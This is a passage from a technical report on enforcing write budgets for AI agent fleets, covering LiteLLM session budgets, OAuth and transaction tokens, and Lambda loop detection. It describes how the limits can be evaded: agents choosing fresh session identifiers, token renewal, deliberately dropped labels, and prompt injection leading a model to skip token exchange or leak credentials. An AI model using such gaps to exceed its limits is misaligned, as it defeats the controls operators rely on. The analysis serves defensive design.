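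Most importantly, somebody has to be able to find out whether an uncertain action took place. Zhu and Wang distinguish three kinds of service:

| What the service offers | What the company can guarantee |
| :--- | :--- |
| It recognises repeated requests, rejects outdated ones and reports past outcomes | The limit holds, and the company can settle an uncertain action once the service responds |
| It gives receipts but doesn't recognise repeated requests | The company can keep an uncertain action charged, perhaps permanently |
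| Only the agent reports what happened | The company's own ledger adds up, but real actions may exceed it |

The billing engineer's company controls the customer database, so it could keep the operation keys and the count there and update them in the same transaction as the address. A transaction either takes effect completely or not at all, so a crash couldn't change the address without also raising the count. If the reply is lost, the agent's software can look up the key. She then wouldn't need most of the protocol, as long as all her writes go to one database.

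Emails and outside payments are harder to handle. If a mail service provides no way to check whether it accepted a particular message, a lost reply may leave a credit in quarantine permanently. Repeating the request to be safe can also do more damage than it would in the database. It might pay an invoice twice, whereas setting an address to the same correct value twice does no harm.

An attacker who gains control of a sub-agent could also exploit the quarantine by having it send requests whose outcomes nobody can confirm, each of which locks up another credit. Zhu and Wang recommend capping how much any one sub-agent can reserve. A low limit on each sub-agent is therefore useful even when the main budget belongs to the whole task.

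### What field data would show

How much this matters in practice depends on how often an action goes through after the software has given up on it, and how much of a budget is locked at any time because of uncertain outcomes. Nobody seems to have measured either for agents in ordinary use.

Suppose 1% of requests time out and one in ten of those goes through anyway, which makes one late action in every 1,000 requests. Under a fleet ceiling of 1,000 writes a day, a company that returned every timed-out write to the budget would exceed the ceiling by about one write on a busy day. Many companies would accept that for address corrections. But late actions probably come in groups, because one network fault can delay many replies at once, so the data would have to include the largest overrun during a single failure as well as the average.

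The amount of locked budget follows from a short calculation. If agents make *r* writes an hour, a fraction *q* of them have an uncertain outcome, and it takes *t* hours on average to settle each one, then the average number of locked writes is

$$r \times q \times t.$$

If there are 125 writes an hour, 1% of them are uncertain, and each uncertain write takes four hours to settle, then five writes are locked on average. That is 0.5% of a ceiling of 1,000. But for a single job with a budget of 20, one locked write is 5% of the total, and the job may have to stop because of it. Strict accounting is therefore less disruptive in a large pool than in a small task budget, unless the service can confirm outcomes quickly.

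Before enforcing any limit, a company could measure how many writes a refund rule would have allowed over the limit and how many a strict rule would have locked. Zhu and Wang suggest starting by giving each action a stable identifier and recording what it uses, without yet promising that the limit will hold. If the company also records when the software stopped waiting and what the service later reported, it can calculate both figures.

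## Can each action be traced to the budget that should pay for it?

Even a ledger that survives crashes and lost messages has to count each write against a budget. When one of the billing engineer's helpers changes a postcode, the change itself doesn't show whether it belongs to her address job, her duplicate-invoice job or a colleague's work. A limit on a single agent doesn't need that information, because the software running the agent keeps the count. A fleet ceiling doesn't need it either, because it covers every write. But a limit on a task or a person works only if each write is reliably labelled with that task or person. The login often can't serve as that label, because many people's agents may share a service account.

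### Session budgets in LiteLLM

LiteLLM, the gateway for model calls that Khan tested, can track an agent's use by session. According to LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets*, the calling program attaches a trace identifier to each call, for example in a header, and LiteLLM counts calls and spending under that identifier. In the guide's example, an agent is limited to 25 model calls and $5 per session, after which LiteLLM refuses further calls in that session. The dollar limit is approximate, as it was in Khan's tests.

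Developers can use two settings to make LiteLLM reject calls that lack the identifier. One applies to calls that the agent makes, and this setting must be on for LiteLLM to keep the session counts. The other applies to calls that other programs make to the agent. It suits a helper that should work only as a sub-agent, since nobody can then start it without naming a session.

The limits are easy to evade if the caller can choose the identifier. In the guide's examples, the caller supplies it as a short piece of text such as "my-session-123". The guide describes a check that an identifier is present, but no check of who issued it or whether it belongs to the caller's task. A coordinator that is allowed to choose its own identifiers could therefore send a new one for each agent. With 31 agents, the limits of 25 calls and $5 would become 775 calls and $155. Using extra keys instead would not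 get around the limits, because LiteLLM applies them across all of an agent's keys.

This can easily happen by accident, because programs often generate a random identifier at startup to help with debugging, and that would give each restarted agent a new budget. If a developer instead copies the fixed text from the example into a real program, all of the agent's jobs share one session, and the first large job can block the rest.

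LiteLLM also deletes each session's counts after an hour by default. The guide doesn't specify whether the hour starts with the first call or the latest one. If it starts with the first, a four-hour job could use its full allowance four times under one identifier. If it starts with the latest, an agent that pauses for an hour gets a new allowance. An administrator can set a longer period, which should be longer than any job could last if the limit is meant to be a true budget.

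A company could fix most of this if the software that starts each task generated the identifier and attached it to every call, so that the agents never chose it. The gateway would also have to reject identifiers that this software hadn't issued.

### The chain of names in an OAuth token

Login standards already have a way to record delegation. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a program act for a user without knowing her password. The program presents a credential called a token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes how a program can trade a token it has received for one that the next service will accept.

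The new token can contain the name of the user and, in a field called "act", the name of the program now acting for her. If that program took over from another, the earlier one appears in a second "act" field inside the first. The innermost name belongs to the program that acted earliest.

Suppose the engineer asks a coordinator to correct addresses, and the coordinator starts a helper that writes to the customer database. The helper's token would list the engineer as the user and the helper as the current actor, with the coordinator nested inside the helper's entry as the previous actor. The database could count the write against the engineer's personal budget or the helper's.

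Charging the task would be harder. The standard has no field for a task, so if the engineer uses the same coordinator and helper for both of her jobs, the tokens for both jobs contain the same three names. The database also couldn't use the coordinator's name instead. Under the standard, previous actors are "informational only", and a service must not consider them when it decides whether to allow a request. The database therefore couldn't refuse a write because the coordinator's budget had run out.

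The record may not be complete either. According to an IETF draft on actor chains (2026), the token exchange standard doesn't define a common way to preserve and validate the path through a series of exchanges. The draft proposes six ways.

### Transaction tokens

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a draft intended to become a standard, proposes a token that does identify a piece of work. Each organisation using the scheme has one token service. The service checks the identity of the program requesting a token, generates a unique transaction identifier, and signs a token that contains it. Programs inside the organisation pass the token along, and any of them can detect a change to it. This prevents callers from making up identifiers, which they can do in LiteLLM.

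*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends this design to chains of agents. The October version is an individual proposal, not a standard. It adds the names of the agent that began the chain and the agent now acting, along with a count of handovers. When the helper takes over from the coordinator, the helper's software asks the token service for a replacement token. The service updates the acting agent and raises the count from one to two, but must leave the user and the transaction identifier unchanged.

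The two formats give the customer database different information about the engineer's chain:

| What the database may need | Token exchange | Transaction token for agents |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| The person | The engineer | The engineer |
| The agent making the write | The helper | The helper |
| The agent that began the chain | The coordinator, for information only | The coordinator |
| Any agents between those two | Named, if every exchange recorded them | Only in the token service's log |
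| The piece of work | No field for it | The transaction identifier |
| Writes left in the budget | No | No |

Even the field that both formats share, "act", identifies a different agent in each. Under token exchange, the outermost "act" identifies the current actor, here the helper. In Raut's format, it always identifies the first agent, here the coordinator, and a new field identifies the helper. A database that read Raut's "act" by the token exchange definition would charge the helper's writes to the coordinator. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications represent delegation inconsistently across token types.

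Raut also requires companies to ensure that the language model doesn't handle token exchange. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page or document that make the model skip an exchange or reveal a credential, so the surrounding software must request the tokens, and they must never appear in the model's conversation. An agent's software may add its own session identifier to help people find the right logs, but Raut forbids services from using it to authorise anything, because nobody can verify it. LiteLLM's session budgets depend on a similar identifier.

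### A name without a balance

None of these tokens contains a running balance. As Zhu and Wang note, Raut's proposal doesn't specify one. If five helpers work under the same transaction identifier, their tokens look the same whether the helpers have made no writes or 19 in total. Adding a budget field that shrinks with each handover wouldn't help much, because it would still only set a ceiling.

The count therefore has to be stored elsewhere and looked up by the identifier. The customer database could keep a table with one row per task and, in the same step as each address change, check that task's count and increase it. The five helpers would then share one limit of 20 writes.

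The token service's log can't replace this table. Raut recommends that the service record every exchange, including the time, the agent and the transaction identifier, and an investigator could use that log to reconstruct the whole chain. But if a helper made 20 writes with one token, the log would show only one exchange.

Counting handovers isn't a substitute either. To stop agents from calling each other endlessly, Raut requires the token service to reject chains beyond a chosen depth. But like other depth limits, this doesn't restrict how many helpers the coordinator starts.

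The transaction identifier may also cover too little of an agent's job. Tulshibagwale and colleagues designed these tokens to last minutes or less, long enough for a request to pass through a company's systems, and their example token is valid for six minutes. An agent's job can last hours. If the coordinator starts a new transaction for each step, a budget tied to the identifier would give it 20 writes per step.

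The coordinator could instead keep renewing the same token. If each token lasts six minutes, a two-hour job would need 19 renewals. Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend limiting renewals that extend a token's life, because a stolen token is more useful the longer it lasts. Read literally, Raut's rule also raises the handover count whenever an agent obtains a replacement token, so a single agent that renewed 19 times would look like a chain of 20 agents.

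A separate task number would avoid both problems. Tulshibagwale and colleagues provide a field for details that must not change during a transaction, such as the number of shares in a purchase order. The company's token service could put the engineer's task number in that field. All the transactions in her address job would then lead to the same row in the database's table, even though each had its own identifier and expired within minutes.

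### How Amazon counts repeated calls

Amazon's Lambda service already counts by lineage, meaning the chain of events that led to an action. Lambda runs a developer's program, called a function, when an event occurs, such as a message arriving in a queue. If the function puts a new message in the same queue, that message starts the function again, and the loop can keep adding charges until someone notices.

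AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* explains how Lambda stops these loops. Each event carries a tracing header that counts how many times it has started the function. Amazon's programming library updates the header when the function sends an event on. After about 16 runs in one chain of requests, Lambda blocks the next run and notifies the developer. The notification can take up to three and a half hours to arrive, but the loop has already stopped by then.

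The header is called X-Amzn-Trace-Id. In an example from AWS, part of it contains a short code for the function followed by the number 5, which means the same event has started that function five times. The developer doesn't choose these values. According to the documentation for one AWS library, the library reads the tracing information that Lambda provides and sets the header itself.

Loop detection is on by default at no extra charge, and AWS (2026) extended it to all its commercial regions in August. This is good evidence that infrastructure can attach a lineage count to ordinary work without every developer having to design one. Developers can still turn loop detection off for a function that is meant to loop.

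Retrying a blocked event doesn't give it a new allowance. The queue may deliver the same message several more times, but Lambda keeps blocking it until the queue reaches its retry limit and sends the message elsewhere. With a session budget where callers choose the identifiers, a retry with a new identifier would start the count from zero.

But Lambda's count doesn't limit the total number of runs. Since the count travels with each event, a function that sends out two messages presumably gives both the same number. If every run starts two more, the runs double at each step, and the number that can happen before any chain passes 16 is

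$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{15} = 2^{16} - 1 = 65{,}535.$$

Lambda's method therefore catches a single loop early, but it couldn't enforce a budget for the engineer's branching task.

Tracing also fails on some routes. Lambda can trace a loop through functions that call each other and through four other Amazon services (two for messages, one for files and one for routing events), but not a loop that passes through any other service, such as the database DynamoDB. Even on supported routes, the function must use a recent enough version of Amazon's library.

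Agents could lose track of the original task in a similar way. Suppose one helper writes "please recheck these addresses" in a shared spreadsheet, and another agent monitoring the spreadsheet picks up the request. Unless the spreadsheet stores the task number next to the note, the second agent can't pass that number on. Muruaga's gateway or any other checkpoint would then receive a valid request from a known agent, with nothing linking it to the original task.

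AWS advises customers to set alarms for unusual numbers of runs and for the account's total bill, because loop detection doesn't cover every route. A fleet ceiling could provide a similar safeguard for agents, since the rechecked addresses would count toward it even if nobody could tell which task they came from.

### Three cases that are hard to assign

In some cases, it is unclear which budget to charge even when the identifiers are genuine. The table shows which budget to charge under each view in three such cases.

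| Case | Single agent | Task | Person | Fleet |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| An existing helper serves several tasks at once | The helper's budget | Unclear if it combines their work | Unclear if the tasks belong to different people | The common ceiling |
| A scheduled job runs after its task has ended | The new agent's budget | Unclear unless the job kept the task number | Unclear unless the job kept the person's name | The common ceiling |
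| Someone restarts one task in several sessions | Each new agent's budget | Unclear unless the sessions share a task number | That person's budget | The common ceiling |

Suppose the company runs a permanent address-checking agent that takes requests from everyone's coordinators. It didn't start as part of any one task tree. If it has its own limit of 20 writes, the rule is clear but unhelpful, because one large job can use all 20 and leave the agent unable to serve anyone else.

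A task limit works better if the checker uses each requester's token for that requester's writes. But to save time, the checker might send the database one command that changes 12 rows for the engineer and five for a colleague. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow exactly one transaction token in a request's header, so all 17 changes would count against the task whose token the checker attached. The count against the engineer's personal budget would also be wrong, unless both tasks were hers.

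The checker can avoid this by sending two commands, but its software must also match each command to its request. If one conversation contains both requests, the software may have to rely on the model to keep them apart. It is safer to start a separate instance for every request and give each instance a single token.

Suppose the coordinator finishes the address job at 17:00, having used 15 of its 20 writes. Before it stops, it schedules a helper for 03:00 to retry some addresses that a postal service couldn't check. The helper may need five writes, and the engineer will be asleep.

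Under a limit for each agent, the helper starts with its own 20. Under a task limit, the answer is unclear because the job could be the end of the old task or the start of a new one. The token rules support treating it as a new task, since Tulshibagwale and colleagues treat scheduled work as a new transaction and the token service may not replace an expired token.

Scheduled work can also lose its connection to the engineer. The program that starts it may request a token for itself or on behalf of a particular user. In Raut's procedure for agents that run on a schedule, the token typically identifies the agent rather than a user and has no "act" field. The engineer's personal limit can then apply only if the scheduler saved her name and the token service accepted it.

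When the coordinator schedules the job, it could set aside the remaining five writes and save the task number with the job. The night helper would draw on those five and stop when they ran out. This works well for a single retry. If the job repeats every night, the five writes will soon be gone, so the job should probably have its own budget and a named person who approves more writes.

If the engineer's address job stops halfway and she restarts it in a new session, the restarted agents may have new identities. Zhu and Wang mention that a retry can rebuild a worker under a new process identity, so software that recognises agents only by that identity would treat the second attempt as unrelated to the first.

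Checks confined to one session also miss the connection, as in Muruaga's test. A personal limit covers both of the engineer's sessions, but a task limit needs a number that remains after those sessions end.

Automatic restarts are easy to trace because the software can reuse the old task number. When a person opens a new session, someone has to decide whether it belongs to the same task. Many companies already give each piece of work a ticket number in a tracking system, and that number could identify the task. Every session opened under ticket 4172 would share that ticket's 20 writes. The engineer could still open a second ticket to get 20 more, but her manager could see that she had opened two tickets for the same table on the same afternoon.

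### When the work leaves the company

Tracing an action to its budget is harder when agents from several organisations take part. The engineer's coordinator might send a batch of addresses to a data supplier's agent, which then makes corrections through the company's public interface. A transaction token from the engineer's company isn't valid at the supplier, because Tulshibagwale and colleagues restrict each token to the systems of one organisation, or to another group of systems with common security rules. They suggest using a separate IETF proposal to carry the identity across that boundary.

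*Cross-domain Transaction Tokens* (Liu and Ni, 2026), also still a draft, describes another way to carry user and program identities between organisations. For privacy, Raut requires the token service to remove internal identifiers before a token leaves the organisation, so that outsiders don't learn how its systems are arranged. A task number is arguably one of those identifiers, so the company might have to send a random reference instead and keep a private list that links it to the task.

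The supplier's agent would also have to return the reference with every correction. If it starts a new transaction and leaves the reference out, the corrections arrive under the supplier's name. The company can then apply one limit to the supplier, but it can't count the corrections against the engineer's budget of 20 writes.

### Measuring the share that nobody can assign

The most useful evidence would come from testing infrastructure-issued identifiers across at least two organisations and counting the actions that nobody could attribute to a task or person. The testers could run jobs of known origin and compare that origin with the label the database recorded for each write. The jobs should include shared helpers, overnight work and restarts, because a test with one coordinator and a few new helpers would avoid most of the difficulties.

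The testers should count wrong labels separately from missing ones. With the checker's combined command, every write would have a label, but five of the 17 would be charged to the wrong task. A company that checked only for missing labels would conclude that its tracing was perfect.

Let *u* be the share of a task's writes that arrive without a usable label, and *B* its budget. If the database allows those writes without charging them, a task that uses its whole budget makes

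$$\frac{B}{1-u}$$

writes in total. With a budget of 20, a share of 5% means about 21 writes, and a share of 50% means 40. The company-wide average can hide much worse cases, however. If 5% of all writes lack a label because one job sends everything through an untraced route, *u* is 100% for that job and its task limit has no effect.

Refusing all unlabelled writes would enforce the limit but might block 5% of legitimate work. The company could instead count them against a small shared budget, perhaps 10 writes a day, and have someone investigate when it ran out. An agent that lost its label by accident could then still finish a minor correction, and one that removed it on purpose would gain very little.
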